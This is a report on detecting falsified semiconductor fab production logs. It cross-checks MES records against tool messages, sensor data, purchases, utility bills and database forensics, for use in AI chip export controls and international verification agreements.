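# Detecting Falsified Semiconductor Fab Records by Checking Them Against Other Sources

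## What a chip fab records and how its records could be falsified

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps on many different machines, which the industry calls tools. The manufacturing execution system (MES) is software that directs wafers from tool to tool and records each move. These records form a production log of which wafers went through which tools and steps, and when.

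Anyone who wants to know how many AI chips a fab has made over the past few years will probably have to start from that log, because the wafers have left the fab. The log's owner may have reasons to falsify it, so an examiner can test it against other traces of the same wafers, such as sensor readings, purchases, electricity meter readings and service notes from the companies that maintain the tools. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this at a working fab. The available evidence consists of documentation of how fabs handle data, proposals for monitoring chip production, and experience from other fields, especially nuclear inspection.

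### The records that one lot leaves

Wafers travel in lots, usually of up to 25, inside a closed carrier. The earliest record of a lot is the purchase paperwork for its blank wafers, which both the fab and the supplier keep. When production starts, the MES assigns the lot a number and a product code that determines the list of steps the lot will follow.

Suppose the first step is to grow a layer of oxide in a furnace. The MES checks that a furnace is free, that engineers have approved it for this product, and that its recent test results and current settings are in order. Then it sends the carrier there and logs the move. The furnace and the factory's host computer exchange messages under SECS/GEM, a family of standards from the industry association SEMI. According to Sakamoto's *Introduction to SEMI's Communication Standards*, the tool reports the wafer's arrival, the start and end of processing,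 and the wafer's departure, and the host replies with the process conditions and the order to start. The E5 standard fixes the content of the messages, E30 sets out a common model of how tools communicate, and E90 covers reports on individual wafers inside a tool. Because these messages come from the tool, a fab that stores them has a second account of every pass (one wafer going once through one tool) in addition to the MES entry.

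While the furnace runs, its sensors record readings such as temperature, pressure and power, typically once a second and far more often on newer tools. These readings are called trace data. A fab with 1,000 tools and 250 signals per tool, at half a megabyte per signal per hour, would collect about 125 gigabytes an hour, or roughly a petabyte a year. Engineers look at most of this data only when something has gone wrong.

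After the furnace, another tool measures the thickness of the oxide. If the reading is out of range, the MES puts the lot on hold until a person or software has measured it again. When the reading is in range, the next tool may adjust its time or power to the thickness measured on that lot. So the fab needs true data about every lot to make working chips, even if it later shows an inspector false records.

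Many wafers have irregular histories. Some break, some belong to lots that engineers split to try different conditions and later merge, and test wafers go through tools only to show that the tools are working. When a tool fails, a technician writes a maintenance entry, which can include the alarm, the serial number of the new part, and sometimes which wafer was in the chamber and how many seconds into its recipe the failure occurred. Many tools also keep a tool counter, a running total of wafers processed or hours of plasma power.

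At the end of the line, the fab may run electrical tests. It then ships the wafers to be cut into chips and packaged, often by another company, which writes its own receipt. This receipt is an outside record, meaning one held by someone other than the fab's owner.

### Who would check a fab's past output

To enforce recent and proposed US chip rules, export-control officials would eventually have to ask what a fab made and for whom, not just what the order form described. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers after a new US rule. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reports that fabs can no longer infer a chip's performance from the customer's specifications. *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that earlier in the year two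 US senators asked for tighter rules to stop contract manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The other likely examiner is an inspector under an international agreement on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that states may have to forgo agreements they would otherwise want if they cannot verify them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of hidden data centres and of large scattered collections of chips among the things to verify. It is hard to see how an inspector could do that without a count of all the chips ever made, because the hidden chips are those left after subtracting the ones that have been located.

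Even a small error in that count could matter. A fab's hidden output is the wafers it made but left out of its log, expressed as a share of declared output. As an illustration, a fab that declares 5,000 wafers of AI chips a month and hides another 2% would hide 1,200 wafers a year, or 36,000 chips at 30 working chips per wafer. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100. If the hidden chips were of that class, they would fill three data centres of that size, or a larger number of small ones that satellites might well miss.

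*The Closing Window* (2026) rates new AI chips as considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) counted fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and suggested that monitoring their production lines might make it relatively straightforward to calculate a worldwide total. That is plausible for chips made after monitoring begins, but an examiner has to rely on records for chips made earlier.

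### What the proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed AI agreements or verification schemes. Six include tracking chip production, and three include inspecting fabs. Most such proposals contain little about how anyone would test the fab's own records.

Several proposals begin with declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to a global registry, backed by supply-chain audits and tracking of key inputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction with nuclear material accounting, and suggests using customs data to track chip flows. The most detailed legal text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,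 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its monitoring starts at fabrication and covers memory, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Where tracking is not feasible, production of AI chips must stop. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

Other proposals would put inspectors in the fab. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips or makes only authorised designs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees, and they consider an opponent state that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Their entry on fab inspections mentions inventory audits but does not describe how an audit would expose a forged log.

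*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, the tools that print circuit patterns. This ceiling can expose a fab that claims more output than it could have produced, but not one that runs at 90% of capacity and declares 80%. The paper lists doctored logs as a way to evade inspections of data centres, but for inspections of fabs it lists only concealed manufacturing capabilities.

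*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) includes the closest proposal to cross-checking in an appendix, as a demonstration of feasibility rather than a policy recommendation. The appendix considers a fab that declares its machines honestly but under-reports what they produce. Three measures would catch this: instruments on the machines or their power systems, monitoring of purchases for undeclared materials, and continuous monitoring of the gates for undeclared shipments. Each gives a figure to compare with the declared one, but there is no estimate of how much the figures would differ at an honest fab. The instruments and gate monitoring also collect data only after they are installed, while purchase checks could cover earlier periods if suppliers still have their old invoices.

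*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) is the best model for comparing documents with documents. In its method, an auditor picks exported chips at random and follows each one through contracts, bills of lading, shipping manifests and the intake records of the receiving facility. This works well for recorded chips, but a chip that was never recorded can't be sampled. The same gap affects the chip industry's own traceability plans, such as the digital thread from raw wafer to finished device in SEMI's *Silicon Provenance*. The thread would help buyers worried about counterfeits, but a fab could keep a perfect one for every declared wafer and none for the rest. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, whether someone has tampered with the chips, and concludes that no single technique protects well enough.

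### What a false log would change

The simplest falsification is to leave wafers out. A fab can omit whole lots, or record 20 wafers in a carrier that held 25. It can also log good wafers as broken scrap, experiments or test wafers. All of these are normal in a fab, so a mislabeled wafer attracts less attention than a missing one.

Relabelling records the correct number of wafers under the wrong product. For example, wafers of an advanced AI chip might be logged under the product code of an ordinary processor. Because the total still matches the purchases of blank wafers, an examiner has to check records that depend on the product, such as recipes, measurements and electrical tests. A fab can also log the wrong product honestly if a customer misdescribes the design, which is the case the new US rule addresses.

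A fab may also want to exaggerate its output, which could impress investors or a ministry that pays subsidies, or earn it a larger quota under a treaty that set quotas from past production. It can also overstate or understate its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If each wafer has room for 60 chips, of which 36 work, and the fab reports only 30 working chips, it has a fifth more than it declared, even though every wafer is in the log.

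A fab could falsify its production dates without changing its total output. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose governing council could limit annual production, and a fab close to its limit in December could record its last lots as January production. A fab could also backdate lots to before a rule took effect. Small shifts in dates will not be visible in yearly totals, but they might be in daily or weekly figures.

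### False entries and later edits

A fab can make any of these falsifications as events happen or afterwards, and the two methods leave different traces. Every log entry has an event time, when something is supposed to have happened, and an entry time, when the system wrote the record. If the fab falsifies the log as events happen, the two times are close together and the log looks orderly. However, the log contradicts the physical evidence, because the tool ran, used power and wore out its parts for a lot that is missing from the records.

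Falsifying records during production is also awkward for the fab. The MES sends the carriers, selects the recipes and passes measurements forward, and it does none of this for a lot outside the system. The fab would have to run the lot by hand, run it under a false identity, or keep a second, true log hidden. The last option seems the most practical for large volumes, but it requires people and software to maintain both logs, and the true one could be found.

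Deleting or rewriting entries after the lots are finished disrupts production less than falsifying them as they are recorded, because the MES works from true data until then. But the edit may leave signs in the log, such as entry times long after the event or gaps in numbering, or an old backup may differ. If the fab published a cryptographic commitment (a short fingerprint of the file) before the edit, any later change to the file would be detectable. Whoever edits the entries must also find every other system that copied the data before the edit.

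### The principle of cross-checking

A single wafer appears in many records that people keep for different purposes. To go undetected, a false log has to agree with all the other records that survive.

| Record | Why someone keeps it | What an undeclared lot adds |
|---|---|---|
| MES moves | To route lots and find them | Entries that a forger must omit, disguise or delete |
| Messages from tool to host | To run tools automatically | Start and finish reports for its wafers |
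| Trace data | To diagnose faults | Sensor curves for each run |
| Measurements | To control quality and adjust later steps | Readings under a lot number |
| Maintenance entries and tool counters | To plan servicing | Extra use, and earlier replacement of parts |
| Purchases | To pay suppliers | Blank wafers, gases and chemicals |
| Shipments | To bill customers and trace deliveries | A delivery that another company received |

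The hard part of hiding lots by deleting their records is making the remaining records consistent with the deletion, especially those that a supplier or a packaging company holds. The number of records to delete grows quickly, but software can handle it. Sakamoto puts the steps needed to form the transistors alone at more than 100. If tools report the start and finish of each wafer at each of 100 steps, a lot of 25 wafers generates 5,000 messages, and 100 lots generate half a million, which software can delete in seconds.

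The examiner works with residuals, the differences between what other sources show and what the production log implies they should show. If the log implies 40,000 passes through an etching tool in a month and the tool's counter rose by 41,000, the residual is 1,000 passes. Undeclared lots would explain it, and so would test wafers that the fab never logged as production. If blank wafer purchases and metered electricity use are also about 2.5% higher than the log implies, a month of unlogged tests on one tool becomes a poor explanation.

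Other fields already check records against other sources. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Nuclear inspectors once found that Syria's account of some imported material did not match the shipping papers. In both cases, the second record existed for reasons unrelated to the check.

However, a forger needs to match only the records that still exist. Storing a petabyte of trace data a year costs money, and a fab that deletes it on a routine schedule removes one of the comparisons without forging anything.

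## Finding out which records still exist

Before comparing any records, an examiner needs to know which ones the fab and its suppliers still hold for the years in question. The examiner first asks for the fab's retention schedule, which lists how long the fab keeps each kind of record before deleting or overwriting it. The fab may not follow this schedule. Some fabs leave old data in place because removing the wrong rows from a database could stop the production line, so a search of servers and old tapes may turn up records that were due for deletion years ago.

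### Why fabs delete data

Sensor readings take up much of the storage space. The earlier estimate of about a petabyte of trace data a year (1,095 terabytes) is based on one reading per second from each of 250,000 signals. Each reading takes up roughly 140 bytes, including the context an engineer needs to interpret it.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Too Much Fab And Test Data, Low Utilization* (January 2021) quotes a software executive who gives ten readings per second as typical. At that rate, the same fab would produce about 11,000 terabytes a year if each reading took up as much space as before. At the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, electrical test files for certain customers had grown from hundreds of megabytes per wafer in 2012 to 15 or 16 gigabytes. A fab making 5,000 such wafers a month would add nearly 1,000 terabytes of test results a year.

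Cost is a weaker excuse for deleting records than it sounds. A petabyte fits on about 50 large hard drives, which is a small purchase for a company that spends billions on tools. But backups, fast access and higher sampling rates multiply the cost, and few managers want to pay it for data nobody reads. According to one estimate in the same article, engineers never look at 80% or more of the data the chip supply chain collects.

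A fab can save most of the storage space by replacing raw readings with summaries, such as the mean, median, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each signal during each run. If a run lasts five minutes, 300 readings of a signal become five numbers, and 1,095 terabytes shrink to about 18. The summary is still evidence that the tool ran and of roughly how it ran. But a forger can invent five plausible numbers much more easily than 300 readings that rise, settle and drift as real ones do.

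Lot history is far smaller, and fabs remove it from the live database mainly for speed. Semiconductor Digest's *Optimizing fab performance with MES-database active archiving* (2003) explains that searches slow as the database grows, which delays the lots. Fabs commonly wanted the transactions that move lots to respond within ten seconds. They can avoid the slowdown by moving old history elsewhere, so it gives them no reason to destroy that history.

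Maintenance entries take up little storage. Semiconductor Digest estimated that 1,000 tools generate 10 to 20 gigabytes of them a year, tens of thousands of times less than the trace data. A fab that says it had no room for its maintenance records should have to justify that claim.

### How lot history leaves the MES

The software company Critical Manufacturing documents the process for its MES in *Database Jobs*. The software copies new data from its live database to a second store every minute. Every five hours it deletes history from the live database if the second store already has it. Once a day it also purges finished items from the live database if their retention period there has ended. An examiner who looks only at the live database may therefore see little besides current work.

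The second store can hold years of history. Critical Manufacturing's *Partitioning* describes how the software splits this history by month and includes the year and month in each file's name. A fab with a lot of data can switch to weekly or daily files. The split lets the software remove history easily, by dropping a whole month at once instead of deleting it row by row.

If the fab also splits its records of finished items in this way, the second store keeps them for 1,800 days by default, a little under five years. The count starts when the live database purges the item, which may be some time after the wafers shipped. A daily job then exports the records as XML text files. Critical Manufacturing's *Archiving* says that the software compares the export with the database and deletes the originals only if no row is missing. The text files may then be the only copy, so if someone deletes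 them without a backup, the data is permanently lost.

The fab controls most of this. It sets the number of days, and if it leaves that setting blank, the software neither exports nor deletes these records. On editions of the underlying database that can't split tables, the software deletes old history with ordinary delete commands, and the fab can choose whether to export it first.

Copies may also survive elsewhere. A fab can mark past months' log files as read-only and back them up once, and that backup would show what the log contained before any later edit. Companies with several fabs may also pool their data. Kioxia (2025), a Japanese memory-chip maker, describes a company-wide system that combines data from eight fabs at two sites. For data stored by a cloud company, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tradeoffs In Archiving Data* suggests asking how many copies the company keeps, where they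 are and when it retires old equipment. The article is written for chip companies worried about losing files, but an examiner looking for surviving copies would ask the same questions.

### Messages lost in a network failure

Some records disappear before they reach the fab's computers. Cimetrix's *GEM Message Spooling Capabilities* (2018) explains spooling, an optional feature of the SEMI standard for tool communication. When the link to the host computer fails, a tool with spooling stores its messages and delivers them after the link returns. The tool must be able to hold messages from at least one processing cycle in memory that survives a power cut, but a tool with only that minimum could lose records if the network stays down for a day.

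When the memory fills up, a setting determines which messages are lost. In the factory-control software described in Mitsubishi Electric's *Spool common settings*, the user sets the maximum number of stored messages and chooses whether the tool discards new messages or overwrites stored ones once it reaches that limit.

Suppose a tool processes 25 wafers an hour, reports the start and finish of each, and can hold 1,000 messages in memory. At 50 messages an hour, the memory fills in 20 hours, so the tool loses 500 messages if the failure lasts 30 hours. The lost messages are from the first ten hours of the failure if the tool overwrites old messages, and from the last ten if it doesn't.

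Even stored messages may be lost, because once the link is back, the host can either collect them or have the tool discard them, according to Mitsubishi Electric's manual. The host can also switch spooling off, and Cimetrix recommends leaving it off until the host's software can handle it. A tool without spooling loses every message from the period of the failure. An honest fab will therefore have some gaps in its tool messages, and the examiner should ask for the network's fault records before drawing conclusions from the gaps.

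### How long each kind of record lasts

Published retention periods for production data are longest for chips whose failure could hurt someone. In 2003 Semiconductor Digest gave a minimum of five years for most fabs, at least seven for those that supply carmakers, and up to 25 for medical devices, aerospace and defence. A typical fab kept one or two years of data online and archived the rest. One of the article's two authors worked for a company that sold archiving software and so had a reason to stress long obligations, but later figures are in the same range. A January 2021 article in Semiconductor Engineering reports 10 to 15 years under military and automotive contracts. An undated page by yieldWerx, which sells data-analysis software to chipmakers, gives 10 to 20 years for these and other high-reliability industries.

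None of these figures is specific to AI chips. Data centres replace their chips after a few years and don't face anything like a car recall a decade later, so fabs probably keep AI chip records for closer to the five-year minimum, unless they apply one rule to everything they make. The yieldWerx software lets a fab set different retention periods for different products. In a fab that does so, a forger could get the evidence deleted sooner by relabelling AI wafers with the code of a product whose records expire early.

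Fabs keep trace data for a much shorter time. According to yieldWerx, engineers keep raw sensor data in fast storage for three months and archive the data they derive from it for longer. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) describes a fault-detection database that might hold only a few days of trace data and a larger system that holds all of it. An engineer could therefore truthfully say that the fault-detection system keeps three days of data when another server holds years of it.

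IEEE suggests in its roadmap that it may be worth keeping all maintenance data, because software that predicts failures learns from past ones. It also notes that people often enter this data inaccurately or leave out the context. An examiner can therefore expect maintenance records to go back a long way and to contain many honest mistakes.

The fab has less control over the remaining records. Accounting and tax rules generally require both the fab and its suppliers to keep invoices for some years, though the rules may differ if they are in different countries. A utility needs its meter readings for billing, and may keep monthly totals long after it has deleted the hourly figures. Tool vendors keep service reports for their own reasons, such as warranty disputes. How long a tool's internal logs last depends mostly on its disk size and its maker's settings.

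| Record | Who decides how long to keep it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lot history | The fab, within its customers' contracts | Text exports, backups, annual totals |
| Raw trace data | The fab's engineers | Summaries of each run |
| Logs inside the tool | The tool maker, through its settings | Copies that service engineers took |
| Maintenance entries | The fab | The vendor's own service reports |
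| Purchases | The fab and the supplier, within accounting rules | Ledger totals |
| Utility meter readings | The utility | Monthly bills |
| Vendor service records | The vendor | Invoices for parts and labour |

### An examiner who arrives in December 2026

Suppose an examiner reaches a fab on 5 December 2026 and asks about its output in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The fab has no military or automotive customers. It deletes raw trace data after three months, and its MES uses the default of 1,800 days and purges each lot from the live database as soon as it ships. The other periods in the table are assumptions, and a real examiner would have to ask the fab, its suppliers and its utility for the actual ones.

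| Record | Retention period | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot history | 1,800 days, then text files | Only if the fab kept the text files | Yes, but about to expire | Yes |
| Raw trace data | 3 months | No | No | No |
| Trace summaries | 5 years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logs inside the tool | 1 year | No | No | Last weeks of the year |
| Maintenance entries | Life of the tool | For tools still in use | For tools still in use | For tools still in use |
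| Supplier invoices | 10 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity use | Hourly for 3 years, monthly for 10 | Monthly | Monthly | Hourly and monthly |
| Vendor service reports | 10 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Packaging company's receipts | 7 years | Last weeks of the year | Yes | Yes |

For 2025, the examiner can compare any lot's history with the summaries from each tool, and the fab's hourly activity with its electricity use. The raw sensor curves are missing, and the tools' internal logs remain only for the last weeks of the year.

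Most of the same checks are possible for 2022, but not for long. Lots that shipped on 1 January 2022 reach the 1,800-day limit on 6 December 2026, the day after the examiner arrives. If negotiating access took six months, the second store would no longer hold the history of the first half of 2022. Records from October 2022, when the United States first imposed broad controls on AI chip exports to China, would reach the limit in the autumn of 2027.

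If the text files for 2019 are gone, the examiner has no production log to test for that year, but can still compare invoices and electricity bills with whatever annual total the fab declared at the time. This could expose a fab that bought far more blank wafers than it reported using. It would miss small shifts in dates within the year, and it would also miss relabelling, because the records that depend on the product have expired.

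### What missing records did to Britain's plutonium account

Britain has tried a reconstruction of this kind. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000) adds up all the plutonium that entered and left Aldermaston, where Britain makes the nuclear components of its warheads. Most of it came from Sellafield, which separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. The original documents for Sellafield's early transfers had been destroyed, but the details survived in its annual accounts. For other sites, early papers were incomplete or missing, so the reviewers pieced together what they could from secondary sources.

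The records showed 16.83 tonnes of plutonium arriving by March 1999 and 13.61 tonnes leaving, so 3.22 tonnes should have remained. The actual stockpile was 3.51 tonnes, 0.29 tonnes more. This difference was about 8% of the stockpile, but the Ministry considered it reasonable because it was only 1.7% of all the plutonium that had arrived. A count of hidden chips is also calculated by subtraction, so a small percentage error in the production figure could cause a large percentage error in the count.

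The Ministry blamed the discrepancy mainly on poor and incomplete records from the 1950s and early 1960s. This is plausible, but hard to test without the missing papers. The surviving records also don't identify the sites that sent another 0.37 tonnes, an amount larger than the whole discrepancy. Some surviving figures were rounded or had no units, according to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. In a companion summary, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the government doubted that any state with such a programme would ever account for all its material with complete accuracy.

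Some of the figures an examiner would want never existed. In 1981, a member of parliament asked how much nuclear material had been unaccounted for in each five-year period since 1960. The minister replied that the industry had introduced the concept only in April 1970 and had no comparable earlier figures (Hansard, 1981).

Old records can also mislead people who no longer understand them. In 1998 a report suggested that 170 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone missing in the 1960s from Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. According to NS Energy, a government review found that the report had misinterpreted the accounting terms in 30-year-old records. The Herald recounts that some people suspected the uranium had gone to the weapons programme, and that the prime minister was accused of misleading Parliament. This is a reason to collect a fab's lists of product codes and status labels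 for each year and, before they retire, to interview the engineers who used them.

For years with complete records, a fab should be able to keep the unexplained discrepancy below 1.7%, because it counts wafers one by one, while plutonium measurements have weighing and sampling errors. For years with missing records, it might do no better than 1.7%. A discrepancy of that size would be almost as large as the 2% of output that the fab in the earlier illustration was hiding.

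### Routine and selective deletion

Missing records are normal in any large organisation. Rock (2016) writes in *A Brief History of Record Management at the National Archives* that officials have destroyed some 98% of British government files, and links this partly to a shortage of shelves. Such routine deletion follows a general rule and removes records whether they would help or harm their owner. At a fab, it should remove every month of records before a certain date and leave every month after it.

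Selective deletion removes particular lots, tools or weeks and leaves similar records in place. It takes more work because, to remove one lot from a month that the fab still keeps, someone has to find its rows in every table that mentions it, and any row they miss will refer to a lot that no longer exists. Semiconductor Digest describes MES databases with hundreds of tables and hundreds of links between them. But a forger could use the archiving software it promotes, which the vendor intended for tidy archives, to follow those links and remove a chosen set of rows together with everything connected to it.

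Comparing the loss with similar records is a good way to tell accidental loss from deliberate destruction. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how British patients came to receive contaminated blood, has a chapter on the destruction of documents. According to its chronology, the government lawyers concerned had recently handled three other major cases without any similar loss. The equivalent at a fab would be a single etching tool with no trace summaries for spring 2024, while 40 identical tools have all of theirs.

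A careful forger could avoid that pattern by shortening the retention period for all records. Cutting it from 1,800 days to 400 would erase almost four years of lot history without singling out any lot. But the fab would lose data its engineers use and might break its customer contracts. The change would also have a date, so the examiner should ask for the current retention schedule, all past retention periods, and the date and approver of each change.

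Companies already have a reason to keep such paperwork. According to Semiconductor Engineering's article on archiving, a company accused of spoliation (deliberately destroying evidence) needs to show why it chose its backup arrangements. An order to preserve records can stop further deletion, but only from the day it arrives. If the fab adopted its deletion schedule years before anyone thought of an inspection, and purged records on time for every product, the missing months are not evidence for or against it.

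## Looking for edits inside the production log

Even a production log that nobody has falsified contains many changed entries, because operators make mistakes and many wafers have irregular histories, so a changed entry alone is not evidence of falsification. The examiner has to check whether the change went through the MES and left the usual edit history, and whether it fits the other entries about the same wafers.

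### How a fab changes its own records

When an engineer corrects an oxide thickness that an operator entered as 1,020 nanometres instead of 102, the MES keeps both numbers. Critical Manufacturing's *History* describes how the company's software does this. The software groups changes under the action that caused them and shows the old and new values for each. The list combines changes from the live database and a second store, so an examiner can see recent and older changes together.

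Other legitimate changes leave different histories, and a forger could misuse any of them.

| Change | Ordinary reason | What the history should contain | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Someone typed a wrong value | Old and new values | Changing a product code or wafer count |
| Undo | An operator logged a move that never happened | The move and its reversal | Removing a pass that did happen |
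| Late entry | The network or the MES was down | An entry time well after the event time | Inserting invented passes |
| Split and merge | Some wafers need different treatment | Both lot numbers and every wafer's number | Losing the smaller lot |
| Scrap | A wafer broke | The wafer, the step and the reason | Passing off good wafers as broken |
| Scrap reversal | An operator scrapped the wrong wafer | The scrap entry and its cancellation | Exaggerating output |

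Lot splits and merges are the hardest to follow. Cortez's *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing* describes an experiment on a single lot of 25 wafers. Groups of wafers are split off at different steps to test another mask or recipe, and only some rejoin the lot later. An examiner should therefore follow wafer numbers instead of lot numbers. Sorters, the machines that move wafers between carriers, can read the wafer number in every slot and report it to the MES.

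A missing history may have an innocent explanation. In Critical Manufacturing's software, a fab can choose which kinds of object keep a history and which properties and operations that history covers. The examiner should ask for these settings and the dates of any changes to them.

### Changes made directly in the database

When someone changes an entry through the MES, the software checks the user's permissions and records the change in the entry's history. A database administrator can skip both steps by sending a command straight to the database, which changes the entry but not its history. If the last change in the history set a lot's quantity to 25 but the entry now shows 22, somebody changed the number outside the MES. The same check can find earlier edits, because the old value in each change should equal the new value in the change before it.

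Direct changes to the database can be legitimate. Critical Manufacturing uses database jobs to run scripts during installations and upgrades, and support staff at many fabs probably use scripts to free lots that are stuck in the software. A well-run fab should have a request and an approval for each change. But the access staff need for repairs also lets them falsify records. The account that Critical Manufacturing's MES uses to reach its database must have the highest level of rights on the server, so anyone with that account's password can change both an entry and its history.

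### Entry times and record numbers

The delay between event time and entry time is the easiest place to see an edit made through the MES. In an automated fab, the software records most moves within seconds. Legitimate late entries tend to come in bursts, after a network failure or at the end of a shift, and involve whatever lots were moving at the time. If 60 events from March 2025 were all entered on one evening in November, and all concern the same AI chip, a network failure is unlikely to explain the delay.

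A forger with direct access can set the entry time to March as well. But databases usually number records in the order they write them. Suppose the log reached number 3,000,000 in March and 3,640,000 in November. A record numbered 3,640,212 with a March entry time would then be out of order.

The general principle is that a cause has to come before its effect. Willassen, in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, turns this into a test that allows for inaccurate clocks. If event A had to happen before event B, then

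τ(A) − d(A) ≤ τ(B) − d(B)

where τ is the timestamp and d is how far the clock was ahead at that moment. For example, the log shows an etch finishing at 10:08 and the cleaning that follows it starting at 10:05. If the etching tool's clock was four minutes fast, the etch really finished at 10:04 and there is no conflict. If neither clock was ever wrong by more than a minute, at least one of the two times is false. Passing the test proves little, because false times can also be in the right order.

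Willassen (2008), in *Finding Evidence of Antedating in Digital Investigations*, tested this approach by asking four people to give a document a false earlier date without leaving detectable evidence. A program exposed antedating by comparing timestamps with sequence numbers and with the order in which the computer had allocated disk space. The sample was small, and a fab's database administrator would know the system better than these subjects knew the computer they were given.

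*Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) describes a similar task, in which ten students had two weeks to swap the order of two events on a running computer. They concentrated on the records that were easier to change. A forger at a fab might do the same and neglect obscure records, such as sorter scans or the MES's count of exposures for each mask. According to the study, odd timestamps can also have innocent causes. A date of 1 January 1970 can come from a forger or from a clock that was never set, because many computers count time from that day.

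Deleting records leaves gaps in the numbering. Some numbers will also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a transaction failing after the database has assigned its number. A fab that starts 200 lots a month and sends each through 400 steps records about 80,000 lot moves a month. If one in 1,000 numbers is lost innocently, a month with no deletions has about 80 missing numbers. Deleting the records of four lots a month, about 2% of output, would add 1,600.

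Critical Manufacturing's software resets its numbering counters every day to avoid large gaps. If it restarts each counter just after the highest remaining number, someone who deletes the newest records before the reset may leave no gap. Deleting a wafer lot's records months later would still leave a gap, because by then the log would contain many higher numbers.

### Copies that no longer agree

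Critical Manufacturing's software also keeps a data warehouse, a separate database for reports, where it totals data from the second store every five minutes. The examiner can recalculate each month's output from the individual moves and compare it with the warehouse's totals and with the reports managers received at the time.

An examiner can make a much finer comparison with an old backup. A backup from April 2025 should match today's log for March 2025, except where someone has since made a correction. If 3,000 entries differ and the correction history accounts for 2,990 of them, the examiner has ten entries to ask about. The test only works if the backup is genuine, but the fab may have made it, stored it and had time to replace it.

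### Remnants in the database's files

A database also keeps a low-level transaction log so that it can recover after a crash. This log would show a direct edit, but *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches* (Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, 2017) describes how an administrator can get around it by switching to a new log file, making the edit, switching to another file and deleting the file that recorded it. The audit log, which lists the commands that users sent, is even easier to get around, because the administrator can turn it off while making the edit.

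Oracle's database temporarily keeps earlier versions of changed rows so that it can reverse changes. In a sample in Oracle's *Managing Undo*, the retention period ranges from about 3 to 24 hours. By default, the database may overwrite these versions sooner if it runs short of space. They can help with recent mistakes, but they don't last long enough for an inspection of last year's output.

A deleted row may remain in storage, because databases usually mark its space as free and leave the contents in place until a new row overwrites them. Wagner and colleagues built a program called DBDetective that recovers rows, including deleted ones, from copies of the disk and memory and checks them against the logged commands. If no logged command could account for a row, someone has probably hidden a change.

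In one experiment, researchers ran two delete commands on a table of 100,000 rows and then removed one of the commands from the log. The hidden command had deleted two rows and the logged one ten. The program recovered all 12 rows but flagged only one as unexplained, because the other hidden row also matched the conditions of the logged command. An examiner can detect the interference from one unexplained row, but can't tell from it how many wafers are missing.

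Remnants of deleted rows disappear as the database is used. In a table of 9,000 rows, the researchers simulated normal activity in rounds of 10 deletions and 20 insertions, and by the end of the third round a new row had overwritten the deleted one. Parts of the deleted row survived in the table's indexes, the lists a database uses to find rows quickly. The fab in the earlier example makes more than 90 lot moves an hour, so its deleted rows could be overwritten quickly. However, if the fab splits its history by month, few new rows go into a month that is over, so a row deleted from an old month might survive much longer. Nobody seems to have tested this on an MES.

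A system administrator can also shut down the database and edit its files without sending it a command. Wagner, Rasin and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Database File Tampering through Page Carving*, did this to a test database and then compared the table with its indexes. They found all five records they had added, all 3,085 they had erased, and 40 of the 41 in which they had changed a value. For the remaining record, they had made the same small change in the index, and they needed an extra index of scrambled values to catch it.

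This method can't detect a change in a column that has no index, so it would miss relabelled wafers if the product code column isn't indexed. Rebuilding an index can also destroy the evidence. After a rebuild, Oracle's database files still contained the whole old index, MySQL's contained part of it, and PostgreSQL's contained none.

The fab may also object to the search, because the examiner needs a complete copy of disks that probably hold its recipes and its customers' secrets. The search is slow, too. In the 2017 tests, the software read about 1.1 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte takes about ten and a half days.

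A fab that prepares in advance can make edits much easier to detect. *Tamper Detection in Audit Logs* (Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg, 2004) describes a modified database that kept every old version of a row, recorded when each version began and ended, and regularly sent a cryptographic commitment to an outside notary. In most tests, this added 9% to 16% to the running time. *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2008) shows how to find when someone made an edit and which data it affected. In its first example, with a commitment every two days and a check every six, the altered data can be dated to within two days and the edit to within six. Neither method helps with years for which the fab made no commitments.

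### How often people catch a forgery

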